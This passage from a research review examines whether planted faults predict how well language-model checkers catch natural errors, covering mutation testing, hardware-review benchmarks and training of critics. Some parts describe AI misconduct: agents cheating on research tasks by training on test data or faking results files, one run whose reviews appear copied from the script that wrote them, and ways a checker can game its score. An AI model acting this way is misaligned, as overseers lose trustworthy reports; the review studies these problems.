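Song discloses several problems with the records. Claude's sessions have no raw output, because the session that ran the experiment transcribed the results into files, and in several runs all 30 files have the same timestamp. In one run of reviews in the original conversation, 92% of the complaints appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song excluded that run, along with 14 failed calls to other models. The exclusion affects whether the results support a benefit from starting a new conversation, which Song's earlier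 study, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), had reported. The difference has a p-value of 0.021 before correction for multiple comparisons if the suspect run is included, and 0.26 if it is excluded.

The main comparison of pairs has weaknesses too. The mixed pair used the best of Claude's three runs in new conversations, which caught 56 errors, while the other two caught 37 and 29. Mixed pairs still did better across all the runs, catching 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, compared with 30.0% to 42.7% for pairs of Claude reviews. But many of Claude's reviews were in English and the answer key was in Korean, so some errors Claude caught may not have been matched to the key, which would make the mixed pair look better by comparison. Nobody checked the matches by hand. The experiment is a reason to try mixed pairs, but only weak evidence that they work.

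### What each design can isolate

An agent may leave a mistake in its work because it doesn't know enough to recognise it, doesn't look for it, repeats the original misunderstanding when checking, or can't fix it. Some designs separate these causes better than others.

| Design | What it can isolate | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Same planted error in the model's or the user's turn | Unprompted correction, with knowledge held constant | How often the agent's own mistakes are of this kind |
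| Model's own error in its original context or a new one | Leniency towards its own work | Whether remaining misses come from ignorance or a repeated misunderstanding |
| Replay of the agent's first solution | How often checks expose natural errors and how often repairs succeed | Why a check missed an error |
| Two models that write and review each other's work | Repairs and damage | Whether the reviewer found the error or solved the task again |
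| Several models on the same planted errors | Overlap in what they miss | Whether a model has particular trouble with its own mistakes |

Shared blind spots are the hardest to isolate, because a second model may catch more errors just by being more capable. It helps to have each model check both its own errors and the other's. Suppose model A misses 40% of its own errors and 25% of B's, while B misses 38% of its own and 27% of A's. On average, the models miss 39% of their own errors and 26% of each other's. Both averages include both models as checkers and both sets of errors, so an overall difference in ability or difficulty can't by itself produce the 13-point gap.

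The same calculation can be done with Xiang and colleagues' repair counts. GPT-5.5 fixed 64% of its own wrong drafts and Claude fixed 30% of its own, an average of 47%. For each other's drafts the rates were 30% and 79%, an average of 54%. The models were about 8 points worse at fixing their own errors, but Claude had written only ten wrong drafts, and one more repair among them would change the result by 5 points. We would need roughly 150 wrong solutions from each model to distinguish an 8-point gap from chance.

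## Whether results on planted faults hold for natural errors

A catch rate on planted faults can support three claims, from weakest to strongest: that it ranks checkers in the right order, that it shows which kinds of error a checker misses, and that it predicts how many natural errors the checker will miss in use. Most of the evidence on these claims comes from software testing, where researchers have argued since the 1990s about whether mutants can stand in for real bugs.

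### Mutants and real bugs in software

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, started from 1,179 changes that the developers of five Java programs had marked as bug fixes. They kept the 357 bugs that a test could reproduce and whose fix they could separate from unrelated changes, so each bug had a faulty and a fixed version of the program that differed only by the fix. A tool then made about 230,000 mutants of the fixed versions, or roughly 640 per bug.

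The researchers first checked whether a test that exposes a real bug also catches mutants that the other tests miss. They compared 480 pairs of test suites, each pair consisting of the developers' tests with and without the bug-exposing test. Adding that test raised the mutation score in 362 pairs (75%). Some of the added tests ran code that no other test had run, which tends to raise the score anyway. But among the 258 pairs in which the added test ran no new code, the score still rose in 153 (59%). In all, 73% of the bugs were linked to at least one mutant in this way.

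They also generated 35,141 test suites with three tools and compared the suites that caught a bug with those that missed it. To keep the comparison fair, they counted only mutants in code that both suites ran. For 182 of the 194 bugs they could test, the suites that caught the bug had significantly higher mutation scores. They concluded that researchers can use mutants in place of real faults when comparing test suites.

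Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that this study had not controlled for the number of tests. A suite with more tests catches more mutants and more bugs because it has more chances to. In nine C and Java programs, including the five Java programs from that study, they found only weak correlations between mutation score and bug detection once they held the number of tests constant. However, the suites with the highest scores still found significantly more bugs than random suites of the same size.

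Both studies can be right, partly because catching a real bug may barely change a suite's score. Just and colleagues found that when a bug-exposing test ran no new code, it caught only two extra mutants on average. Two mutants out of 640 raise the score by about 0.3 percentage points, and two suites of the same size will usually differ by more than that for reasons unrelated to the bug. Papadakis and colleagues similarly found that fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real bugs. A tester who tries to catch every mutant will eventually write a test for those few, and that test will probably catch the bug too. But a score of 75% for one suite and 70% for another is weak evidence of which suite caught them.

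Holding the number of tests constant may also not be the right comparison. Testers raise their mutation score mainly by adding tests, so controlling for the number of tests removes part of the benefit. And having more tests doesn't help much by itself. Just and colleagues used a tool called JCrasher that generated almost 48,000 tests per suite on average, but only 0.6% of its suites caught the bug, because it detects only crashes. Another tool, EvoSuite, averaged 68 tests per suite, and 22% of its suites caught the bug.

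Language models differ in how readily they flag work as wrong. A model that rejects more work will catch more planted faults and more natural errors, so the two catch rates could rise together even if the planted faults were unlike any natural errors. A test of whether one rate predicts the other has to take false alarms into account.

### Real and planted bugs in the same hardware designs

RTLReviewBench, Mahmud's benchmark of hardware reviews, allows a direct comparison of how well language models catch planted and natural errors. It has 114 matched pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each pair has a correct module and a buggy one for the same specification. In 97 pairs, the bug is a natural error that a language model made when writing the module, and in the other 17 an engineer planted it by hand. Every correct module passed a simulation and every buggy one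 failed it. The reviewing models saw one module at a time and had to judge it without running a simulation.

The 12 models accepted 59 buggy modules and rejected 325 correct ones, so false alarms were 5.5 times as common as misses.

| Model | Buggy modules passed | Correct modules rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
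| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

Models rejected correct modules because they misapplied Verilog's rules, enforced requirements that weren't in the specification, or objected to legal but newer features of the language. The answer format made this worse because models had to give their verdict before their reasons. In 15 cases, a model gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite conclusion. When Mahmud asked for step-by-step reasoning first, GPT-4.1's false alarm rate fell from 59% to 19%, but its miss rate rose from 2% to 9%.

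For 42 of the designs with natural errors, Mahmud also had a mutant of the correct module, made by one small change such as swapping an operator or reversing a comparison. The 12 models missed the natural error in 28 of 504 cases (5.6%) and the planted one in 9 of 504 (1.8%). The specification and the correct module were the same in both cases, so any real difference must come from the errors themselves. Mahmud suggests that a planted error is easier to spot because it is a single wrong symbol, while a natural error is part of code that a model generated to look right.

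The difference is less certain than the number of verdicts suggests, because the 504 verdicts cover only 42 designs and several models may have missed the same difficult bug. The difference would remain without Llama 3.3 70B, which accounted for 9 of the 28 misses on real bugs and 4 of the 9 on planted ones. The miss rates would then be 4.1% for real bugs and 1.1% for planted ones.

Mislabelled pairs could have distorted the results. The benchmark originally had 120 pairs, on which the models missed bugs 118 times in total. Half of those misses came from six pairs in which the supposedly buggy module did the same thing as the correct one. Three of these modules failed the simulation because they contained an explicit time delay that made their output lag behind the test's clock. The other three failed because of how the simulator handled the start of the run. Removing the six pairs cut the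 miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%. The three modules with delays also accounted for every miss on bugs from one code generator, which had made most models seem to miss 30 to 50% of that generator's bugs.

All six mislabelled modules had counted as natural errors, which made natural errors look harder to catch than they are. Planted faults are easier to check because there is a record of what changed, while for a natural error someone has to work out whether anything is wrong and, if so, what.

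### Estimating how many errors remain

Gerald Weinberg had the idea of hiding known errors in a program, and in 1972 Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, turned it into a formula. The method became known as error seeding. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, return them to the water and see what share of the next catch is marked.

Error seeding assumes that a checker finds the same share of natural errors as of planted faults. It follows that

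estimated natural errors = natural errors found × faults planted ÷ planted faults found.

Suppose an experimenter plants 20 faults in a program, and a reviewer finds 15 of them as well as 30 natural errors. The program contained about 30 × 20 ÷ 15 = 40 natural errors, so about 10 remain unfound.

The formula's assumption can be tested on Mahmud's 42 designs, where the true number is known, by treating the 504 verdicts on real bugs as if they were 504 separate errors. The models found 476 of the real bugs and 495 of the 504 planted ones, so the formula gives

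476 × 504 ÷ 495 ≈ 485.

This is within 4% of the true total, but it implies that the models missed about 9 real bugs, when they missed 28. Users care about the errors that remain, and the estimate of those is about a third of the actual number.

The formula also requires someone to confirm each natural error that the checker reports. The models rejected 111 correct modules in the same comparison. If nobody had checked those rejections, the experimenter would have counted 587 errors found instead of 476, and the formula would have given an estimate of 598 errors when there were 504.

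For a single model, the estimate is even less useful. Six of the 12 models caught all 42 planted bugs, so the formula predicts that they missed no real ones, but each missed between one and three. Chance could explain this, because a checker that would miss as many as 8% of such planted bugs might still catch all 42. Planting several hundred would reduce the role of chance, but it wouldn't help if the planted bugs were still easier to catch than natural errors.

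The experimenter could instead multiply the estimate of remaining errors by the ratio of the two miss rates, which is about 3.1 here. But with so few misses, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 7. There is also no reason to expect the same ratio for written reports or stronger models.

### Looking real and being hard to catch

Making planted faults look more realistic doesn't necessarily make them as hard to catch as natural errors. In *SWE-Synth*, Pham, Phan and colleagues (2025) deleted the bodies of functions and classes from Python projects and had a language model rewrite them from the surrounding code and documentation. They kept the versions that failed at least one of the project's tests. Nobody told the model to make a mistake, so these bugs are close to natural errors, except that the researchers chose where they could occur. In one example, the new code didn't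 handle invalid input, which is a mistake a hurried programmer might make.

Eleven people with Python experience then tried to tell these synthetic bugs from real ones reported on GitHub. They saw the faulty code, the fix, the error log and a short description. Of their 377 answers, 55% were right. They labeled 45% of the synthetic bugs and 35% of the real bugs as synthetic. The ten-point difference is barely larger than chance would produce with so few answers.

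So the synthetic bugs looked real, but they were easy to catch with tests. The median bug caused eight of the project's existing tests to fail, and by design every bug caused at least one to fail. In the collection by Just and colleagues, only one test exposed the bug in 80% of cases, typically a test that the developers had added or strengthened in response to it. A project's existing tests would therefore catch all of the synthetic bugs but miss many real ones that look just as natural. By contrast, the `>` mutant of the delivery program looks like a textbook exercise, but neither of the original tests caught it.

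Making a fault look natural keeps a language model from spotting it by signs of editing, but doesn't determine how much reasoning or evidence the model needs to find it.

Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) defined realism by behaviour instead in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*. They studied 86 real faults in the code or data used to train neural networks, such as wrong labels or an unsuitable loss function. They asked whether the test inputs that expose a mutant also expose the corresponding real fault. An input exposes a fault if the correct network classifies it correctly and the faulty one doesn't. Because training involves chance, they trained each version five times.

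For each test input *t*, let *M*(*t*) be the share of training runs in which it exposes the mutant, and *F*(*t*) the share in which it exposes the real fault. The researchers calculated two measures by summing over all inputs:

coupling strength = Σ min(*M*(*t*), *F*(*t*)) ÷ Σ *M*(*t*)

overlap = Σ min(*M*(*t*), *F*(*t*)) ÷ Σ max(*M*(*t*), *F*(*t*)).

Suppose 10 inputs expose the mutant in every run, 30 expose the real fault, and 6 expose both. The coupling strength is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6, so an input that exposes the mutant will probably expose the real fault too. But 34 inputs expose at least one, so the overlap is 6 ÷ 34, or about 0.18.

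Mutants made by changing the data or the training program behaved more like the real faults than mutants made by altering a finished network. But most kinds of these more realistic mutants had a median coupling strength between 0.5 and 0.6 and a median overlap of only about 0.15 to 0.25. Random variation between training runs lowers both measures, so even a perfect imitation of a real fault might not score 1. The tool that made these mutants used rules drawn from studies of real faults, but this didn't ensure that the same inputs would expose both the mutants and the real faults.

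### Ranking checkers

The most modest claim can be tested on Mahmud's 42 designs. When the 12 models are ranked by their accuracy on buggy and correct modules together, the order is almost the same with planted bugs as with real ones (rank correlation of about 0.95). However, the correct modules were the same in both cases, and most of the models' mistakes were false alarms on those modules. Much of the agreement therefore comes from testing the models twice on the same correct modules.

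The misses alone are much less informative. The six models that caught every planted bug missed 4.4% of the real ones, while the five that each missed one planted bug missed 3.8%. Llama 3.3 70B was by far the worst at catching both planted and real bugs, but the planted bugs didn't help to rank the other eleven models because they were too easy and there were too few of them.

This fits the evidence from software testing, where a much higher mutation score usually means a better test suite but a slightly higher one means little. It also fits Delcourt and colleagues' comparison of class-diagram checkers, in which rankings based on planted defects mostly matched those based on expert judgements. So planted faults can probably be used to distinguish good checkers from bad ones, provided that the scoring also counts false alarms. Nobody has shown that they can be used to reliably rank checkers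 that are nearly equal.

### Showing what a checker misses

Planted faults can reveal weaknesses only in catching the kinds of fault that the experimenter plants. Just and colleagues examined the 95 bugs, 27% of the total, that had no linked mutant. For 25 of them, a more thorough version of an existing mutation operator would have helped, for example one that swaps two arguments of the same type or deletes a `return` statement. Another 7 needed a new operator, such as one that removes a call that converts text into a safe form. The researchers could think of no suitable operator for the other 63. In 37 of those, the programmer had used a wrong or oversimplified algorithm, and in 7 the program contained code that should have been absent.

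Language models can write a wider range of faults than fixed rules can. Wang, Chen and colleagues studied 851 real Java bugs and report a bug detection rate of 76% for mutants written by language models and 44% for those made by fixed rules. With the best combination of model and prompt, 52% of the mutants were linked to a real bug. The models tested are now old, so current ones may do better. But this evidence is about test suites, and a fault that leads a programmer to write a useful test isn't necessarily one that a language model would overlook.

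Planted faults can also suggest which natural errors models are likely to miss. On the full set of 50 planted hardware bugs, the 12 models missed 10 out of 600, and 6 of those 10 were swaps of the two outcomes of a conditional expression. The models may have trouble with conditional logic in general, but so few misses can't establish that, and the experiment didn't check whether natural errors of this kind are also harder to catch. The evidence about deletions is stronger, because models missed them unusually often in several benchmarks. Models probably overlook natural omissions too, but that is still worth testing.

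### Predicting the miss rate in use

Planted faults can be easier or harder to catch than natural errors. Mahmud's rule-made mutants were easier. Andrews and colleagues (2005) found that mutants resembled real faults, while hand-planted faults appeared harder to detect. All of their real faults came from one C program of about 6,000 lines. Other researchers repeated the comparison on the same program with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between mutants and real faults. Benchmarks that discard every fault a model can find, as Xi and colleagues' did, are harder still by design. An experimenter can therefore get almost any miss rate by choosing different faults.

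Natural errors can be hard to collect, which makes it hard to measure their miss rate directly. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) wanted recordings of agents cheating on machine-learning research tasks, for example by training on the test data or writing a fake results file. Agents rarely cheated when the instructions forbade it, and the natural cases covered only a few types. The researchers ended up with 41 natural cases and 128 in which a model had inserted the forbidden commands into an honest recording and changed the later output to match. In their benchmark, HackBench, a model has to identify the exact commands. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 5, caught 73% of them on average, and 70% of its flags were correct. These scores combine natural and planted cases, so they don't show whether one kind is easier to catch.

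Natural errors can also give a misleading detection rate if the collection contains only errors that somebody noticed. Li, Jin and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the recordings for possible natural cases, which people then checked. Cases the model overlooked never entered the benchmark, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models they tested. Collections of software bugs have a similar problem, because a bug that no user has reported isn't in the bug tracker. A checker may therefore do better on known natural errors than on those nobody has noticed.

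To avoid this, the experimenter needs a random sample of the agent's ordinary work and an oracle that examines all of it, including the artifacts that the checker passed. If the true miss rate is about 5%, measuring it to within two percentage points takes roughly 450 independent natural errors. If one artifact in three is faulty, the oracle has to examine about 1,400 artifacts to find that many. Planted faults take much less work, so an experimenter might use them to compare versions of a checker from week to week and repeat the measurement on natural errors when the agent or its tasks change substantially. Without that measurement, a 2% miss rate on planted faults doesn't justify telling users that the checker misses 2% of the agent's errors.

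## What models learn when trained on planted faults

Developers use planted faults to train checkers as well as to test them. A model learning to find errors needs many examples with the error marked, and planting faults provides them when natural errors are rare or disputed. However, the model may learn to catch planted faults while remaining poor at catching natural errors.

In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) trained an earlier kind of bug detector, a small neural network, to spot places where a programmer had used the wrong variable. Half of its training programs contained a planted bug. The network was almost perfect on new planted bugs, but its catch rate fell by 56% on real bugs from GitHub. When the researchers added correct code in realistic proportions, only 3% of its flags were right.

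### CriticGPT

OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that comments on code, was an early large case of training on planted faults (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). OpenAI trains ChatGPT on contractors' ratings of its answers, and built CriticGPT to help those contractors. Planting bugs avoided two problems with having contractors compare critiques of ordinary ChatGPT answers. Many of those answers have no serious bug, and a contractor who hasn't spotted a bug can't tell which critique missed it.

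In what the researchers call tampering, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also ran an existing critic on the altered code and were supposed to confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

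The same contractor then rated four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one consisting of the contractor's own descriptions. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the ratings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The one-in-three rule suits this kind of training because if all the model's critiques catch a bug, comparing them gives no information about how to catch it.

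On code with inserted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT also caught many more of the bugs than the human contractors did, although the contractors had spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. An earlier rater had noticed these bugs in ChatGPT's code, so people found them easier to catch than the inserted ones.

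Training on planted bugs also helped with natural ones. Models trained only on critiques of unmodified code did much worse on both kinds in an automated evaluation judged by GPT-4. Contractors' ratings agreed more often when they had a description of a known bug, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that this helped by making the reward model more accurate. If so, planting bugs helped mainly by improving the ratings, and the bugs didn't need to closely resemble natural ones.

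CriticGPT also found errors outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. People then reviewed the answers in which it reported a problem, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave only 6% a similarly poor rating. This comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's advantage, because the 24% appears to cover only answers that it had flagged.

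But the training also taught CriticGPT to omit many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On natural bugs, the basic version could be less thorough than ChatGPT, though ChatGPT had also had more training.

CriticGPT invented bugs too, less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people. Most of its training examples contained a planted bug, so it had little practice at finding nothing wrong. That may have contributed, but the researchers didn't test it. They did find a way to adjust the balance between catches and inventions. For each program, a search produced 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

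reward model's score + *k* × number of passages criticised.

A larger *k* selects longer critiques, which catch more real bugs and contain more invented ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

A critic might also learn to recognise signs of editing instead of bugs. McAleese and colleagues checked for obvious signs by training classifiers to tell whether code had been tampered with. Small classifiers did poorly, which suggests that the contractors left no crude traces. Larger ones did better, but they may have recognised either the bugs or subtler traces. The classifiers poorly predicted what a critic could catch. Critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time in the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong.

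CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI has since built a reviewer for everyday use, trained as part of GPT-5-Codex, that can read a whole code repository and run programs. Its developers accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that is often wrong. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company.

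The reviewer's comments led to code edits 46% of the time on changes written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on changes written by people. With a small computing budget, the reviewer also found fewer of the known problems in Codex's code than in human code. One possible reason is that the same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, so it may miss the same problems in both roles. The post doesn't say whether the training included planted bugs, so the reviewer's success isn't evidence for or against training on them.

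### Training one model to plant errors and another to catch them

McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that inserted bugs differ considerably from a language model's natural errors, and proposed training models to insert the bugs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematical reasoning in *SPC*, training two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One, the "sneaky generator", changes a correct step in a solution into a wrong one, and the other, the critic, judges whether the step is correct. If the critic catches the error, it gets a reward of +1 and the generator gets −1. If the critic misses it, the rewards are reversed.

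The generator could win by making harmless changes, so a third model tests each one. It tries to finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The change counts as an error only if the model succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. The critic also sees correct steps half the time, which discourages it from flagging everything.

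The researchers tested the critic on mistakes that models had made naturally and people had marked. On the ProcessBench benchmark, the average of its catch rate and its acceptance rate for correct steps rose from 70.8% to 77.7% over two rounds of training on planted errors. On DeltaBench, which contains longer reasoning, the average rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, entirely because the critic raised fewer false alarms. It accepted 68.2% of correct steps, up from 45.9%, while its catch rate fell from 64.0% to 52.8%.

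The difficulty of the planted errors also mattered. After the first round, the new critic missed only 13.2% of the generator's errors, and adding data from this pairing lowered the ProcessBench score from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues got the 77.7% by pairing the generator with the original critic, which missed 32.5%. The critic didn't learn only from planted errors, because it was first trained on about 21,800 critiques of human-marked steps, including natural mistakes.

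### Planted errors in a model's own reasoning

CriticGPT and SPC judge work they are given. Teaching a model to catch its own mistakes as it works has proved harder. Self-driving cars provide a precedent for this. A car trained only on good driving may drift towards the edge of its lane without having learned to return, so engineers shift the camera's position at random during training and teach the car to steer back.

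Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried the same approach with reasoning. They used three small models (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B) on four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku. They trained one version of each model only on correct solutions. For the other version, they planted one to four errors in a fifth of the solutions.

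Each planted error took up three steps. In one multiplication, the model had to add 9,872 and 86,380. The first step gave 106,252, the second was "Ah! I made a mistake", and the third gave the correct answer, 96,252. The training taught the model to produce only the second and third steps, so that it wouldn't learn to make the error.

The researchers based the planted errors on mistakes they had seen models make, such as carrying a digit wrongly. To check how well the planted errors matched real ones, they collected 100 multiplication solutions in which each model had made a natural error. At the step where the model went wrong, they generated 10,000 planted errors. These included the model's exact error in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 99.0% for gemma-3 and 96.0% for Llama-3.2. The researchers don't report a similar check for Sudoku.

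They then cut solutions off just after the first error and had the models continue. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, gemma-3 recognised 83% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones. Qwen2.5 did better on multiplication, recognising 100% of planted errors and 78% of natural ones, but the share it corrected fell from 99% for planted errors to 40% for natural ones. In a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the original mistake.

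The natural errors came from the version of each model trained only on correct solutions, so they were a closely related model's mistakes rather than the model's own. The effect on final answers was also small. Accuracy rose by less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku it rose by about 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 and not at all for gemma-3.

One possible explanation is that checking a step of arithmetic is about as hard as doing it. Wu and colleagues tested this by adding Sudoku, where checking a move is much easier than finding one, but error recognition fell there too. They conclude that natural errors depend on context. The planted errors included almost every mistake the models made in multiplication, but were placed at random.

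This difference could matter a great deal because a planted error often lands on a step that the model would have got right, so redoing the step exposes it. Redoing a step that the model got wrong may only repeat the mistake, as in the recount of bicycle trips by return date. Researchers could test this by planting a different error at exactly the steps where the model goes wrong. If the model still rarely recognized the errors, the cause would be the step rather than the kind of error.

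The experiment covers very small models, two simple tasks and one training method, in which the model imitates written corrections. Wu and colleagues suggest their results help explain why reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts works better, but they didn't run that comparison.

Some results are more encouraging, but they come from tests that supplied the errors. In Tsui's study, fine-tuning on 5,306 correction traces helped a small model, but mainly on planted errors. *Pigeonholing* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on conversations that already contained mistakes. When the model later received conversations with mistakes in its own earlier turns, its accuracy was 43% higher than after the same training without planted errors. The gain extended to subjects outside the training data, such as law and philosophy. This training helped the model recover from a bad start, but the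 result doesn't show that it would notice a new mistake of its own.

### Finding the failing step in an agent's run

When a team of agents fails, a developer wants to know which agent went wrong and at which step. People have labelled few such failures, and the main benchmark, Who&When, has 184, all of which occurred naturally. Two projects trained models for this task on planted faults, then tested them on Who&When.

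*Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started with successful runs by six kinds of agent team. A model sabotaged chosen agents by altering their instructions or replacing their output, using a list of 14 kinds of error that other researchers had drawn from natural failures. The study kept the 9,533 sabotaged runs in which the task then failed, and trained several models to name the faulty agents and the kinds of error. The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, for Qwen2.5-14B before and after it was trained to reproduce the correct labels.

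| What the model had to identify | Planted faults: before | Planted faults: after | Natural failures: before | Natural failures: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty agent | 36 | 77 | 50 | 51 |
| Kind of error | 20 | 28 | 2 | 10 |
| Both together | 5 | 17 | 0 | 4 |

The model's score for finding the faulty agent more than doubled on planted faults but barely changed on natural failures. Its score for naming the kind of error in natural failures improved, but it started near zero. Weaker models gained more. With reinforcement learning, the score of Qwen3-8B without its reasoning mode rose from 28 to 51 for finding the faulty agent in natural failures. But the trained models all ended between 44 and 54 on that measure, about the same as several larger models without training.

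With longer training, scores on planted faults kept rising, while scores on natural failures peaked after two passes through the data and then fell. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the model learning the style of the synthetic data. They chose to stop at two passes after seeing this result, so the scores on natural failures are probably slightly too high.

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined planted faults with natural ones. For planted faults, the researchers corrupted one step of a successful run and kept the run if it then failed. For natural failures, they had a model propose a correction to each step in turn, reran the task from there, and labelled the first step whose correction led to success. This gives natural errors a known location too, if the run can be repeated and somebody can check the final result.

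They used more than 2,000 labelled runs to train Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning. Half of the reward was for naming the right agent and half for getting close to the right step. If the model's guess was *d* steps away, the step half was multiplied by e^(−*d*²/2), so a guess one step off earned 61% of that half and a guess two steps off earned 14%.

When tested on natural failures without the task's correct answer, the model identified 21% of failing steps on the hand-built part of Who&When, up from 3% before training, and 37% on the rest, up from 6%. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, scored 19% and 39%. Judging from the percentages, the hand-built part has only 58 runs, so AgenTracer's lead there is one run. The improvement over the untrained model is large, but the training mixed planted and natural failures, and no experiment separates their effects. AgenTracer therefore shows that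 planted faults can be part of training that works on natural failures, but not that they are enough on their own.

### Learning from real mistakes

He and colleagues did separate the two. For each type of bug, they had about 150,000 planted bugs but only several hundred real ones. They compared several ways of training a detector and tested each on real bugs among a much larger amount of correct code.

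| Training | Wrong variable: flags that were right | Wrong variable: bugs caught | Wrong operator: flags that were right | Wrong operator: bugs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | 3% | 35% | 10% | 49% |
| Real bugs only | 0% | 0% | 48% | 26% |
| Both mixed together | 6% | 24% | 13% | 42% |
| Planted bugs, then rare planted bugs | 36% | 6% | 27% | 6% |
| Planted bugs, then rare real bugs | 65% | 14% | 52% | 44% |

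In the last two rows, the second stage used mostly correct code, as in real projects. With this change alone, the detectors flagged less code and a larger share of their flags were right, but they missed almost every bug. Using real bugs in the second stage improved both the share of flags that were right and the share of bugs found. Planted bugs were useful too, since a detector trained only on real ones never flagged a wrong variable. Mixing everything worked poorly, probably because the planted bugs far outnumbered the real ones.

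Collecting even a few hundred real errors can be expensive, but a trainer can get a model to make mistakes without asking for them. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) told an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 to add features to existing software, and recorded a bug whenever its work broke an existing test. They also told the same agent to insert bugs on purpose. The accidental bugs were spread across 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.3 for the deliberate ones, and were closer in type to bugs in human-written code. They were also harder to fix, with Claude Sonnet 4 repairing 41% of them and 55% of the deliberate ones.

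When the researchers trained Qwen3-32B on successful repairs, training on accidental bugs gave results 2% better on real software bugs than training on deliberately created ones, with about half as many examples. The gain is modest, and it reflects repair rather than detection, since the model received a description of each bug. The mistakes were also made by Claude, not by the model being trained.

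*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) trains an agent partly on its own faulty work. One agent plants bugs and another tries to fix them. The planting agent gets the highest reward for bugs that the repairer fixes occasionally, and less for those it always or never fixes. When a repair fails, the still-faulty program becomes a new bug for the repairer to solve. These new bugs occur where the repairer actually goes wrong, unlike the randomly planted errors in Wu and colleagues' experiment. But the method needs tests that can detect a failed repair, and work such as reports and designs usually lacks them.

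### What seems to decide whether the skill transfers

Including some natural work in the training seems to help. Transfer to natural errors was weakest where all the training faults were planted, as in Aegis, the Sudoku and multiplication experiments, and the detectors trained only on planted bugs. CriticGPT, SPC and AgenTracer, which also learned from unaltered model output, did better. But these projects differ in many other ways, including model size. Only He and colleagues varied the natural errors while keeping the rest of the training similar, and they used small, older networks.

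Results may also depend on whether the model judges finished work or has to interrupt its own. The clearest failure came from a model correcting itself partway through a solution, while the better results came from separate checkers. The training method could explain part of the difference, since the separate checkers mostly learned through reinforcement learning. But when Kong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on the same planted faults with reinforcement learning and with imitation, neither method was clearly better on natural failures. Reinforcement learning scored higher at finding the faulty agent (54 against 51), and imitation scored higher at naming the kind of error (10 against 4).

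Training data should include plenty of correct work, because a checker trained only on faulty work doesn't learn when to report nothing. The planted faults should be ones the model sometimes catches. The trainer should also keep one set of natural errors for deciding when to stop training and another for the final test, because the score on natural errors can fall while the score on planted faults rises.

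The most useful experiment for self-verification would train three copies of one capable model on the same number of errors each. One copy would train on errors planted at random, one on errors planted at steps where the model tends to fail, and one on the model's own mistakes. Testing each copy on new mistakes of its own would show whether planting errors where the model tends to fail is enough to make them useful, or whether the trainer has to collect and label real ones.

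## How a fault-catching score can be gamed

A model trained on planted faults can score higher on those same faults without getting better at checking its work, even if nobody intends this. Reinforcement learning makes whatever behavior earned a reward more frequent, and a developer who tries fifty prompts and keeps the best-scoring one does much the same by hand.

A checker can score well by flagging everything, by listing so many complaints that one of them matches, by recognising traces of the edits that planted the faults, or by learning which kinds of change the experimenter makes. A system that plants the faults it has to catch can also make them easy to find. Only a few studies have trained checkers on planted faults, so much of the evidence comes from models trained on other tasks with a faulty grader (the program or model that scores answers). That evidence applies to fault-catching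 only by analogy.

### When flagging pays

Suppose a checker earns 1 for a catch, loses *c* for a false alarm, and earns nothing for passing an artifact. If the artifact is faulty with probability *p*, the expected reward for flagging it is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *c*,

which is positive when

*p* > *c* ÷ (1 + *c*).

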